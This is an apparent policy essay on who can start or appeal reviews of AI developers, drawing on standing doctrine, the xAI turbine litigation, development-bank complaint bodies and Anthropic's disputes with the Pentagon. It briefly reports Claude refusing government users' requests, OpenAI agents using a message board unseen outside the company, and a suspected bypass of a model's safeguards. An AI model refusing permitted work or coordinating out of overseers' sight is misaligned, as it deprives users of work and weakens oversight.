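If groups could start a review only after the model had hurt someone, it would be clear who qualifies, but the review would come too late to prevent that harm. The people harmed might not be compensated either. According to a lawsuit described in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

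### What federal courts require

The US Supreme Court set out the federal test for standing in Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992). A plaintiff must show three things:

- Injury: the plaintiff has suffered a concrete, personal harm or will suffer one imminently.
- Causation: the harm is fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct.
- Redress: a ruling for the plaintiff would probably prevent or repair the harm.

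The case concerned American support for projects abroad that threatened endangered animals. Two members of an environmental group had visited the animals' habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to go back, but had no definite plans. The Court held that a wish to return "some day" was not an imminent injury. Justice Kennedy suggested that a plane ticket or a date for the trip might have been enough. The Court also held that Congress could not avoid the test by letting anyone sue to make the government follow the law.

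Someone in Ohio who feared a future Google model would struggle with all three parts. Courts have since accepted a "substantial risk" of harm in some cases. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. But that estimate covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't show that Google's next model would cause a disaster.

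Redress is difficult for the same reason. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe next year and Google's models account for a tenth of that risk. An order stopping Google would still leave a 0.9% risk, or more if its customers switched to an equally dangerous competitor.

A federal court in New York applied the test to an AI model in November 2024. News organisations complained that an AI company had removed copyright information from their articles before training on them, and that the model might reproduce the articles in future. Mondaq's *New York Court Holds Firm* reports that the court dismissed the case for lack of standing. The court considered the risk of copying remote because the model drew on so much other material. Plagiarism is a much smaller harm than a pandemic, but the plaintiffs had the same difficulty showing that a general-purpose model would hurt them in particular.

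A harm that many people share can still be grounds for a lawsuit if it is concrete. In Federal Election Commission v. Akins (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over information about political spending that they said the law entitled them to see, even though other voters lacked it too. If a law gave the public a right to a developer's safety test results, people denied those results might therefore have a stronger claim than people who only had a general fear of the model. More recently, courts have been stricter about claims over missing information, so plaintiffs would probably also have to explain why they needed the results.

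### Can a group count the money it spends fighting a danger?

Campaign groups sometimes claim an injury of their own, arguing that the defendant forced them to divert staff and money from other work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024). Medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the drug regulator's decisions to make the abortion pill mifepristone easier to obtain. They said they had spent heavily on studies, petitions and public education in response.

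The Court unanimously held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something. Otherwise, any group could sue over any policy it disliked once it had spent money writing about it. The Court distinguished a 1982 case in which a landlord had lied to Black people about whether flats were available. The organisation that sued ran a housing counselling service, and the false information directly interfered with it.

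California's state courts don't have to follow the federal test. In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), the state's Supreme Court decided that diverting resources can count as losing money or property, which the Unfair Competition Law requires for a private plaintiff to sue. The association, which represents doctors, objected to how the insurer Aetna treated doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association said its staff had spent at least 200 hours responding, partly by advising members.

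The court held that staff time is worth money, so an organisation that diverts it in response to a threat to its mission has suffered a loss. But the organisation can't count what it spends on the lawsuit or on preparing for it, so a group can't create its own injury by hiring a lawyer.

### The lawsuit to freeze AI development

Four nonprofits will probably need the California rule. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco Superior Court. Athrappully reports that they want an immediate injunction to stop each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than any of its current models. They also want the court to stop AI systems from autonomously directing AI research, according to Nagle in *Just the Docs*.

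In the suit, the nonprofits make a single claim under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Because the nonprofits aren't suing over the nuisance directly, they may be able to rely on the resources they lost instead of showing a harm different from everyone else's.

The advocacy groups suing the AI companies say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the harms that advancing models threaten, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models* mentions responses to nearly daily AI crises. In federal court, this argument would closely resemble the claim that the Supreme Court rejected in 2024. It could succeed in a California court if the groups can show what work they stopped doing and that the money didn't go on preparing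 the lawsuit.

Some of the four may find that easier than others. Public Citizen campaigns on many consumer issues, so it could point, for example, to a drug-pricing project that lost two staff members to AI work. The Alliance for Secure AI would have more trouble, because responding to AI risks is its ordinary work. One plaintiff with standing may be enough for the case to continue.

Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* names Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, as the groups' lawyer. An attorney general can sue without showing a loss, but Platkin no longer holds that office, so he needs clients who have suffered one.

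No ruling on standing or the injunction had emerged by early December. Even if the nonprofits have standing, they will have to prove that the companies are breaking the law. California judges can also decline an unfair-competition case that would draw them into complicated economic policy, and freezing five companies' research might well do that.

An injunction would also be hard to enforce. UA.News reports that Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, said a pause would need government inspections, not just limits on public releases. A judge could appoint an expert to monitor the companies but would not have a staff comparable to a regulator's.

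The nonprofits are asking for something close to a veto over new models. A request for evidence that each company had run the tests it promised would be much easier to grant, and would burden the companies far less if the concern were mistaken. But it wouldn't satisfy the plaintiffs, who think the companies can't control their models even by following their own rules.

### How citizen suits work

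People who live near a data centre have a stronger tool in the Clean Air Act, which lets any person sue a polluter in federal court for breaking certain rules, including the rule that a large new source of pollution needs a permit. Lujan still applies, so somebody must have suffered an injury.

Before suing, a citizen generally has to send a notice to the polluter, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then wait 60 days. In that time the polluter can fix the problem or the government can take over. If the government is already diligently pursuing the same violation in court, the citizen can join its case but usually can't start a separate one. The notice gives public authorities the first chance to act, but they can't block a complaint by ignoring it.

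The civil penalties go to the US government, not the plaintiffs. That removes one reason to bring weak cases, although the court can order a losing company to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs.

### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, has received two such notices. In June 2025, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center gave it 60 days to discuss the gas turbines at its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to Bug.hr's *Južnjački aktivisti protiv xAI-ja, budućeg najvećeg AI podatkovnog centra na svijetu*. xAI had run as many as 35 there, and the NAACP said that none had a permit. The company eventually removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports. The notice may have helped, but xAI had started taking some turbines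 away before the NAACP sent it.

The second dispute concerns a gas plant in Southaven, which powers Colossus 2 across the state line in Memphis. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the plant's turbines needed no air permits because they stood on trailers and were "temporary" and "mobile". Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. In January 2026, the EPA said in a new rule that a turbine on a trailer could still count as stationary.

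The NAACP sent its notice on 13 February and sued 60 days later, on 14 April. To show injury, its complaint describes several members who live nearby. One is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines. She worries that breathing the pollution will harm her lungs, enjoys her time outdoors less because of it, and wears earplugs at night against the noise. To show that a court could remedy this, the complaint adds that she would worry less if the plant cut its emissions. An organisation can generally sue on behalf of members like her if the case fits its purpose, so the NAACP doesn't have to show that it diverted resources.

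The complaint asks the court to stop the plant until it has permits, to require pollution controls and to impose penalties for each day of violation. On 6 May, the NAACP (2026) also asked for an injunction to stop the turbines while the case runs.

In June the Department of Justice stepped in on xAI's side, arguing that its right to join a citizen suit includes a right to dismiss the whole case. National Law Review's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* describes the department's reasoning that enforcing federal law is the executive's job and that the penalties belong to the government. The department also said that the suit conflicted with federal priorities on AI, energy and national security, and its filing included a Pentagon statement that the armed forces rely on xAI's models. A lawyer at Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, called the department's position a claim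 to "veto power over citizen suits".

Judge Debra Brown rejected the claim on 19 October. She let the government join the case but not end it. She reasoned that Congress meant people to be able to sue "even when federal and state governments may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). If the government could dismiss any citizen suit, citizens could start reviews only of violations the government wanted pursued.

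On 30 October, Brown also denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. xAI had argued that the NAACP could not prove direct personal injury, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that Brown found that the plaintiffs had standing under the Act, that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules and that citizen suits were constitutional. These findings remove xAI's main justification for not having permits, but the NAACP still has to prove its case. Brown had not yet ruled on the injunction.

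As the case proceeded, the number of temporary turbines in Southaven rose from 27 to 69. In July, SpaceX agreed with the state regulator to remove them all between August 2026 and July 2027, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (2026). A permanent plant with an air permit will replace them. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the board upheld the permit for the plant's 41 turbines after a hearing on 9 and 10 November. On 30 November, the federal government asked Brown to let it appeal her refusal to dismiss the case, according to *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026).

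The nurse could therefore win the lawsuit and still live beside a gas plant. The court can make xAI get permits and fit better controls, but it can't give the neighbours a veto over the plant. The temporary turbines may also be gone before the court rules.

### When neighbours can challenge a planning decision

State courts have their own rules on who can challenge a decision to approve a building. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, challengers must own or occupy property close to the site and show that they will suffer a harm different from the general public's.

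Virginia's Supreme Court applied this test in Morgan v. Board of Supervisors of Hanover County (2023), which concerned a supermarket distribution centre. Nearby homeowners said it would bring noise, traffic and bright light to their homes. A lower court had dismissed their case, but the Supreme Court found that they had standing and let it continue. Ten years earlier, the same court had denied standing to neighbours of a planned sand and gravel mine because their complaints were too general. Neither case involved a data centre, but data centres also produce noise and light at night, so a homeowner challenging one would do well to describe the specific effects she expects at her own home.

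Timing can matter as much as standing. In May 2026, a Minnesota court temporarily blocked construction on a site of more than 100 acres in Pine Island that was meant for Google, after an environmental group argued that the city's review of the project was inadequate. *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* (Batt, 2026) points out that such a victory can achieve little if it comes after the data centre is finished. The court acted before construction in Pine Island was due to start in July, but in Southaven the turbines were already running when the NAACP sued.

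### Complaint bodies in development lending

Courts are expensive, and most decide whether someone broke the law rather than whether a company kept its own promises. Two complaint bodies in development lending are a closer model for reviewing AI commitments, because they examine whether a lender followed its own policies. They deal with dams, roads and power plants, so any lessons for AI are by analogy.

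The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993. Two or more people who share a concern can ask for an investigation if they believe that the Bank's failure to follow its policies has harmed them or is likely to. They must live in the borrowing country, and they must have raised the problem with the Bank's managers first. The Panel does not accept complaints about how contracts were awarded, complaints made more than 15 months after the loan closes, or complaints that repeat earlier ones and offer no new evidence.

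The Panel has 15 business days to decide whether to register a request. Managers then have 21 to respond, and the Panel has another 21 to check eligibility and recommend whether to investigate. The Bank's board approves or rejects the recommendation, but under its own rules it isn't supposed to judge the merits at that stage. After an investigation, managers propose remedies and the board decides on them.

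A single person can complain, directly or through a representative, to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies. The ombudsman first checks whether the project involves the IFC, whether the complaint concerns environmental or social harm, and whether the project may affect the person complaining. If both sides agree, it mediates between them. Otherwise, it looks for early signs that the IFC broke its policies and that this plausibly led to the harm. If it finds them, it investigates.

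| | Inspection Panel | IFC ombudsman |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Two or more people with a shared concern | One or more people |
| Who approves an investigation | The Bank's board | The ombudsman |
| Time allowed before that decision | About 11 weeks, plus the board's own time | About 30 weeks without mediation |
| Does a complaint pause the project? | No | No |

The Panel received roughly 170 requests in its first three decades, fewer than six a year, though the bank approves several hundred projects a year. It fully investigated about a quarter of the requests. The ombudsman accepted roughly 200 complaints in its first two decades, about ten a year, and often rejected more than half of those it received.

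Some complaints had large effects. In 1995 the World Bank withdrew from the Arun III dam in Nepal, the subject of the Panel's first case. In 2015 the Bank cancelled a $265 million road project in Uganda, about a year after villagers told the Panel that construction workers were sexually abusing girls.

Others achieved much less. In 2011, people who fished near a coal power plant in Gujarat, India, complained to the ombudsman that it was damaging their livelihoods. The ombudsman found serious failings in how the IFC had supervised its $450 million loan, but nobody had to act on the findings. The IFC disputed many of them, and the plant kept running. The villagers then sued the IFC in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the IFC was not completely immune from lawsuits, but the villagers then lost in the lower courts because the case was mainly about conduct in India.

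### Would open access cause floods of complaints, delay and capture?

These figures don't suggest that letting affected people complain leads to a flood of cases, and citizen suits haven't led to one either. The Sabin Center's *The End of Citizen Suits for Environmental Protection?* puts them at more than 2,000 in over five decades, or about 40 a year across the United States.

The numbers may be low partly because villagers often don't know who financed the dam upstream, and some fear retaliation if they complain. A review body for AI could receive far more complaints, since AI companies are well known, more than a billion people use AI, and a chatbot can draft a complaint in seconds. If one user in 100,000 complained each year, a body covering all of them would receive more than 10,000 complaints a year. Many would concern the same few incidents, so the Panel's rule against repeats would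 greatly reduce the workload. For example, one review of the Hugging Face break-in could answer complaints from 3,000 people who had read about it in the news.

The chance to collect settlements can attract weak complaints. Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public without having lost anything. Some lawyers used the law to threaten car repair shops and other small businesses over trivial violations, then collected settlements. Voters responded by requiring plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Most of the trouble seems to have come from the settlements, and neither the Panel nor the ombudsman offers these to a lawyer who complains about somebody else's project.

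Delay has so far hurt complainants more than companies. In Southaven, more than eight months passed between the notice and the ruling that the case could continue, and the plant more than doubled its number of turbines. The ombudsman's 30-week wait would be even less suitable for AI models, because the developer might have replaced the model before a review opened. An AI review body would have to screen complaints within days.

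Fear of delay is more reasonable when a complaint can stop work, as in Pine Island, though a judge there had to decide that a temporary halt was justified. Complaints to the two development bodies don't stop work by themselves, but at both bodies they have led lenders to change or abandon projects.

A well-funded group could capture the process by using other people's harm to pursue its own aims. The Panel reduces this risk by requiring at least two affected people and by letting a foreign organisation represent them only in exceptional cases. The NAACP would pass a similar test in Southaven, because its Mississippi branch has more than 12,000 members, including over 140 in the county where the turbines stand. But residents of a poor neighbourhood may need outside lawyers to challenge SpaceX effectively, so a strict ban on national organisations would mostly protect the company. It would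 be better to require groups to get the residents' written permission and disclose who is paying.

### What each group should have to show

The Panel's threshold seems about right for local harm. Two residents who can describe how a data centre affects them should be able to start a review of its permits and of any promises about noise, water or power bills. They should first give the company notice, but 60 days is too long when a company can install dozens of turbines in a few months. Two or three weeks would be enough for a reply.

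When a complaint concerns model risks, a review body should ask what evidence the complainant has and which promise the complaint concerns, rather than who is affected. If a nonprofit notices that a developer's risk report leaves out a test that its safety framework requires, the omission is worth a review, whatever the nonprofit's size and whether or not it has lost money. A complaint that AI in general is too dangerous doesn't identify a broken promise, so it belongs with legislators, or with a court if the nonprofits' lawsuit succeeds.

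This rule would miss problems that leave no trace outside the company, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used. A public-interest group could partly make up for that if it were entitled to answers to narrow questions, such as whether and when the developer ran a particular test. If the developer refused to answer, or gave an answer that contradicted its own published documents, the group would have grounds to request a review.

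## Who should be able to appeal a finding, a refusal or a failure to act?

A group that requests a review may be refused or get no reply, and a developer that has been reviewed may think the finding is wrong. Either may want to appeal to another body, but the law treats their appeals very differently.

How much an appeal can change depends on how strictly the body hearing it examines the original body's work. Suppose a regulator finds that a developer skipped a promised test and orders it to withdraw a model. A court could study the evidence and decide for itself whether the developer ran the test. It could also ask only whether a reasonable regulator could have made the same finding, or only whether the regulator followed the right procedure. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer has a fair chance of winning under the first kind of review and much less chance under the other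 two.

| Appeal | What the court examines | How strictly | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer against an adverse decision | The decision, the reasons and the procedure | Usually whether the decision was lawful and reasonable | The decision normally applies unless the court pauses it |
| A requester against a refusal to open a review | The refusal and any reasons for it | In the US, usually not at all | The developer carries on |
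| Anyone against an authority's silence | Whether the authority had a duty to act and is late | The court may order an answer but seldom says what it must be | The developer carries on |

### Anthropic's appeals against the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts and subcontracts.

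Anthropic had to go to two courts because each law has its own route of appeal. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a company that receives notice of an exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that can hear the case. Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in a federal trial court in California. It filed both cases on 9 March. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says it received the written determination only on 19 March, so it filed ten days before it could read the full reasons.

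By late March, the California court had blocked the measures before it. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation it was reviewing. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. But it agreed to hear the case quickly.

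On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum that the Pentagon wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Anthropic by email that they were "very close" to a deal.

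Lin also found that Anthropic could have corrected a basic mistake if the Pentagon had consulted it first. The memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't access or shut down the model once the Pentagon installed it. Lin refused to treat the procedural failures as harmless, because an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the decision. She also refused to delay her permanent injunction by a week.

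The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. It asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", while the law at issue in the California case covers only those from an "adversary". The government therefore didn't have to show that Anthropic meant harm. The court treated the failure to notify Anthropic in advance as a harmless error.

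The wording of the two laws and how closely each court looked at the facts both explain much of the difference. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to Claude's past refusals of government users' requests. Lin noted that the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit also accepted that the Pentagon had needed to act too quickly to consult Anthropic, though Hegseth had allowed up to six months to stop using Claude.

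Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She warned that the ruling would let the government exclude any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can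 keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that, because there were two designations, the government needed to win on only one of them.

In this dispute the government punished a developer for keeping a model commitment. The Americans whom the surveillance limit protects could not appeal to the D.C. Circuit themselves, because only a company that had received notice could petition. The American Civil Liberties Union and others could file supporting briefs only because Anthropic had challenged the designation. If Anthropic had given up the limit in February, there would have been no designation to challenge.

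### The order that took two models offline

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two new models. The order was harder to challenge because it relied on export controls. The models were available again on 1 July.

Companies usually challenge federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which Lin applied in California. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from that kind of review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or clearly exceeds the department's powers, but both are harder to win than a claim that an order was unreasonable. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, reports that three D.C. Circuit panels have restricted some constitutional claims when the plaintiff could have argued that the government exceeded its authority under a statute.

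The export regulations give a company directly harmed by most kinds of export decision 45 days to appeal within the department, to the under secretary who runs the export-control bureau. The decision stays in force unless the under secretary agrees to pause it, and the under secretary need only rule within a "reasonable time". This is a weak check on an urgent order, particularly if the under secretary helped make the order.

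Anthropic got its models back before the 45 days were up. A court might not have been faster. In the Pentagon case, the California court took up to 18 days to grant a temporary block, and the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse Anthropic's emergency request for a pause.

The public learned largely from Anthropic that the government acted because of a suspected way around one model's safeguards. Without a fuller explanation from the government, outsiders can't tell whether it found a serious danger or overreacted to a minor one. A short statement of the type of risk and the evidence for it would have helped, even if the technical details had to stay secret.

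### Why US courts rarely review a decision not to act

Someone who wants the government to act against a developer has a much weaker position in court. The leading case is Heckler v. Chaney (1985). Prisoners awaiting execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued.

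The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. It reasoned that an agency has to choose how to spend its limited resources, and that a refusal usually doesn't use the government's coercive power against anyone. A court can still review the decision if Congress has set out when the agency must act. The Court left open whether courts could also do so if an agency had abandoned its duties altogether or wrongly believed it had no power to act.

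Suppose Congress created a federal AI regulator, and a nonprofit gave it evidence that a developer had skipped a promised test. If the law said the regulator "may" investigate, the nonprofit probably couldn't challenge a refusal in court. A law saying the regulator "must" investigate any complaint with specific evidence would give a court a rule to apply, though the nonprofit would still need standing to sue.

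A law on union elections imposes this kind of duty on the Labor Secretary, who must investigate a union member's complaint and sue if there is probable cause to believe that someone broke the law. In Dunlop v. Bachowski (1975), a losing candidate challenged the secretary's refusal to sue over a steelworkers' election. The Supreme Court required the secretary to give written reasons. Judges could check whether those reasons were arbitrary, but they couldn't hold a trial on whether the reasons were factually correct.

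An agency's failure to respond is easier to challenge than a refusal if the law requires a response. Federal courts can order an agency to take a specific, legally required step that it has unreasonably delayed. In 2007 two environmental groups petitioned the EPA to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos on food. A court ordered the agency to respond in 2015, and it denied the petition in 2017. The groups challenged the denial and won in 2021, but another court overturned the resulting ban in 2023. Most AI models would be obsolete long before a 16-year process like this ended.

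State courts can let more people sue. In California, a resident can sometimes ask a court to make an official carry out a clear public duty without showing personal loss. So a resident might be able to sue if the state's emergency office never reviewed a developer's incident report under SB 53, but not if it ignored a report from a member of the public.

### What Europeans can do about a failure to act

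Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets people sue an EU institution for failing to act. They must first call on the institution to act. If it hasn't stated its position within two months, they have another two months to go to court.

Few outsiders can sue the Commission for failing to act. A private person can do so only if the missing decision would have been addressed to them or would have concerned them directly and individually. A university researcher who believes that OpenAI skipped a required risk evaluation would meet neither condition, because the Commission would address any order to OpenAI and she would have no closer connection to it than millions of other people. The Commission could also defeat her claim by replying that it doesn't plan to act, because that reply would end its silence. If she then challenged the refusal, she would face a similar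 test for standing.

An institution's discretion over whether to act can also block a challenge. In 1989 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a case by Star Fruit, a Belgian banana trader that wanted the Commission to take action against France, because the Commission was free to decide whether to do so. The AI Act's scientific panel would probably also struggle to challenge the AI Office for missing its two-week deadline to respond to an alert, since an advisory group is unlikely to be able to sue in its own name.

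Complainants have stronger rights in EU competition law. A company with a legitimate interest can report a suspected breach, such as a cartel, and go to court if the Commission rejects its complaint. In a 1992 case brought by the Italian car dealer Automec, the court ruled that the Commission may decide which complaints deserve priority but must examine them carefully and explain why it rejects them. The EU could give the same rights to people who complain about AI models, as long as they have specific evidence.

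The researcher could also complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. Any EU citizen or resident can complain without showing that the problem affected them, but they must contact the institution first and complain within two years of learning about the problem. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files and recommend that it reply or explain itself, but can't order it to investigate OpenAI. A complaint might work well if the Commission lost the researcher's letter or didn't explain a delay, but she would have little to gain if it simply disagreed with her.

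Environmental groups have better access because of the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that the EU and most European countries have joined. It requires those countries to let qualifying members of the public challenge breaches of environmental law, including failures to act. The procedures must be fair, timely and not prohibitively expensive. The United States hasn't joined, so the treaty doesn't help the neighbours of the turbines in Southaven.

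Under the EU's Aarhus rules, an environmental group that has existed for more than two years can ask an EU institution to reconsider an act or omission that may breach environmental law. The group normally has eight weeks to ask, and the institution has 16 weeks to answer. The group can then go to court. Since 2023, a petition can also qualify if it has the support of at least 4,000 people from five or more EU countries, with at least 250 from each.

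These rules could help a group that objects to an EU decision on data centres' water or energy use. They wouldn't cover a skipped test for dangerous capabilities, because that isn't a breach of environmental law. But they show that a law can give organisations standing because of their purpose and record, without requiring them to prove that they were harmed themselves.

### Does the law push authorities towards doing too little?

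OpenAI can challenge a Commission order to restrict one of its models because the order is addressed to it. If the Commission decides not to act, the people whom an order would have protected usually can't challenge that decision. This gives officials a reason to close doubtful cases, since a mistaken order is more likely to end up in court than a mistaken refusal. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the American version of this imbalance soon after Heckler v. Chaney.

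Appeals could add a lot to an authority's workload. Suppose an authority has 10,000 staff hours a year, investigating a developer takes 500 hours, and defending the resulting order in court takes another 1,500. The authority could then handle only five contested cases a year, while closing a file would take almost no time.

The main objection to allowing appeals against refusals is that they would use the same limited hours as the authority's cases. If 100 people appealed and each appeal took 200 hours, the authority would need 20,000 hours, twice what it has. Checking only the written reasons might take 20 hours per appeal, or 2,000 in total, but the authority would still have to give up one of its five cases. If only the 25 people with specific evidence could appeal, these checks would take 500 hours, a quarter of one case. The shortage of hours is therefore a much better reason to limit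 appeals than to rule them out.

Another reply is that an order uses the state's power directly against a company. Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon dispute could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and a smaller company might not survive a similar loss. When an authority rejects a complaint, the complainant is normally no worse off than before. This difference justifies a fuller appeal for the developer and a quick ruling on whether to pause the order. It is a weaker reason for denying the complainant any appeal, because a person can also suffer badly when an authority fails to stop a danger.

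The events of 2026 don't fit the asymmetry argument neatly. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department acted within days against a company that could afford excellent lawyers, and ten states sued OpenAI. Politics and public attention can outweigh the fear of an appeal. But the argument is mostly about obscure cases, such as a missing risk evaluation that few voters have heard of. It is hard to measure how often officials drop such cases, because dropping one may leave no public record.

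It therefore seems right to check orders more strictly than refusals, but to give people with specific evidence one chance to have a refusal examined. The examiner should ask only whether the authority considered the evidence and gave a sensible reason. If it did not do both, the authority should have to decide again. If the examiner could make the decision instead, an appeal body with little knowledge of AI could end up choosing the authority's cases.

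### What an appeal needs to work

An appeal needs a written record from the time of the decision. In the Pentagon case, Lin could compare the designation with a dated memorandum and with emails from the same week, which made it much harder for the government to rely on new explanations. A record written after someone appeals is less reliable because its author knows which decision they have to defend.

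The authority should also send its reasons to whoever can appeal. A developer needs them to find and correct errors, and without them a complainant can't tell whether the authority rejected her evidence or never read it. If part of the evidence is secret, the authority can at least name the promise at issue and its main finding in a summary.

Both the first decision and the appeal need deadlines. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule on Anthropic's petition, even after agreeing to expedite the case. It ruled five days before the Pentagon's deadline for ending all its work with Anthropic. For a request to open a review, two weeks for the first answer and two more for an appeal would be enough in most cases. If the authority didn't answer in time, its silence should count as a refusal, so that the requester could appeal without first asking a court to order a reply.

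Finally, the appeal should go to a body that did not make the first decision. The export-control appeal fails this test if the under secretary approved the original order, and under the EU's Aarhus rules an institution first reviews its own conduct. For a routine refusal, a different official in the same agency may be enough. Appeals against an order to withdraw a model, or against a refusal to examine evidence of serious danger, should go to someone outside the agency.

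## How could one set of rules divide these rights among the parties?

An appeal only helps people who are allowed to start a review. The existing rights to start one come from contracts, company policies and laws written for different purposes, so a supplier may be able to check an invoice while a researcher can't find out whether a developer skipped a test. A legislature, or a group of developers that agreed on a common code, could replace these separate rights with one set of rules. Either would first have to decide how widely to grant the right to start a review.

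### Three positions on who should have standing

The narrow position gives standing only to contract parties and public authorities. Goldberg and Hansen (2025) defend a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank. They want public officials to enforce AI laws, with private lawsuits only for people seeking compensation for an injury. They argue that deciding whom to fine for an AI error, and how much, takes a prosecutor's judgement, and that a lawyer who keeps the penalties has the wrong motive.

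Their evidence comes from American laws that attract lawsuits from people who suffered no injury. One law lets a consumer claim up to $1,500 for an unwanted call or text, and people filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than the year before. Under a disability law, one woman filed more than 600 lawsuits in five years over the websites of hotels where she did not intend to stay.

The legal scholar Eugene Kontorovich offers another defence in *What is Standing Good For?* (2007). When a government action affects many people in the same way, letting any of them sue can lead to high bargaining costs and strategic behaviour. A similar problem would arise in AI if any of a million users could block a model's release. The developer would have to settle with all of them, and the last could demand a very large payment. This risk counts against giving many people a veto, but much less against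 letting them request a review.

Officials also seem to get better results. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined about 1,060 AI incidents and found that cases started by regulators were far more likely to have concrete consequences than those led by private actors. But this may be because regulators choose stronger cases. They also often need outsiders to tell them where to look. In South Korea, the journalist Ko Narin exposed deepfake pornography in schools before the government investigated the role of the messaging service Telegram.

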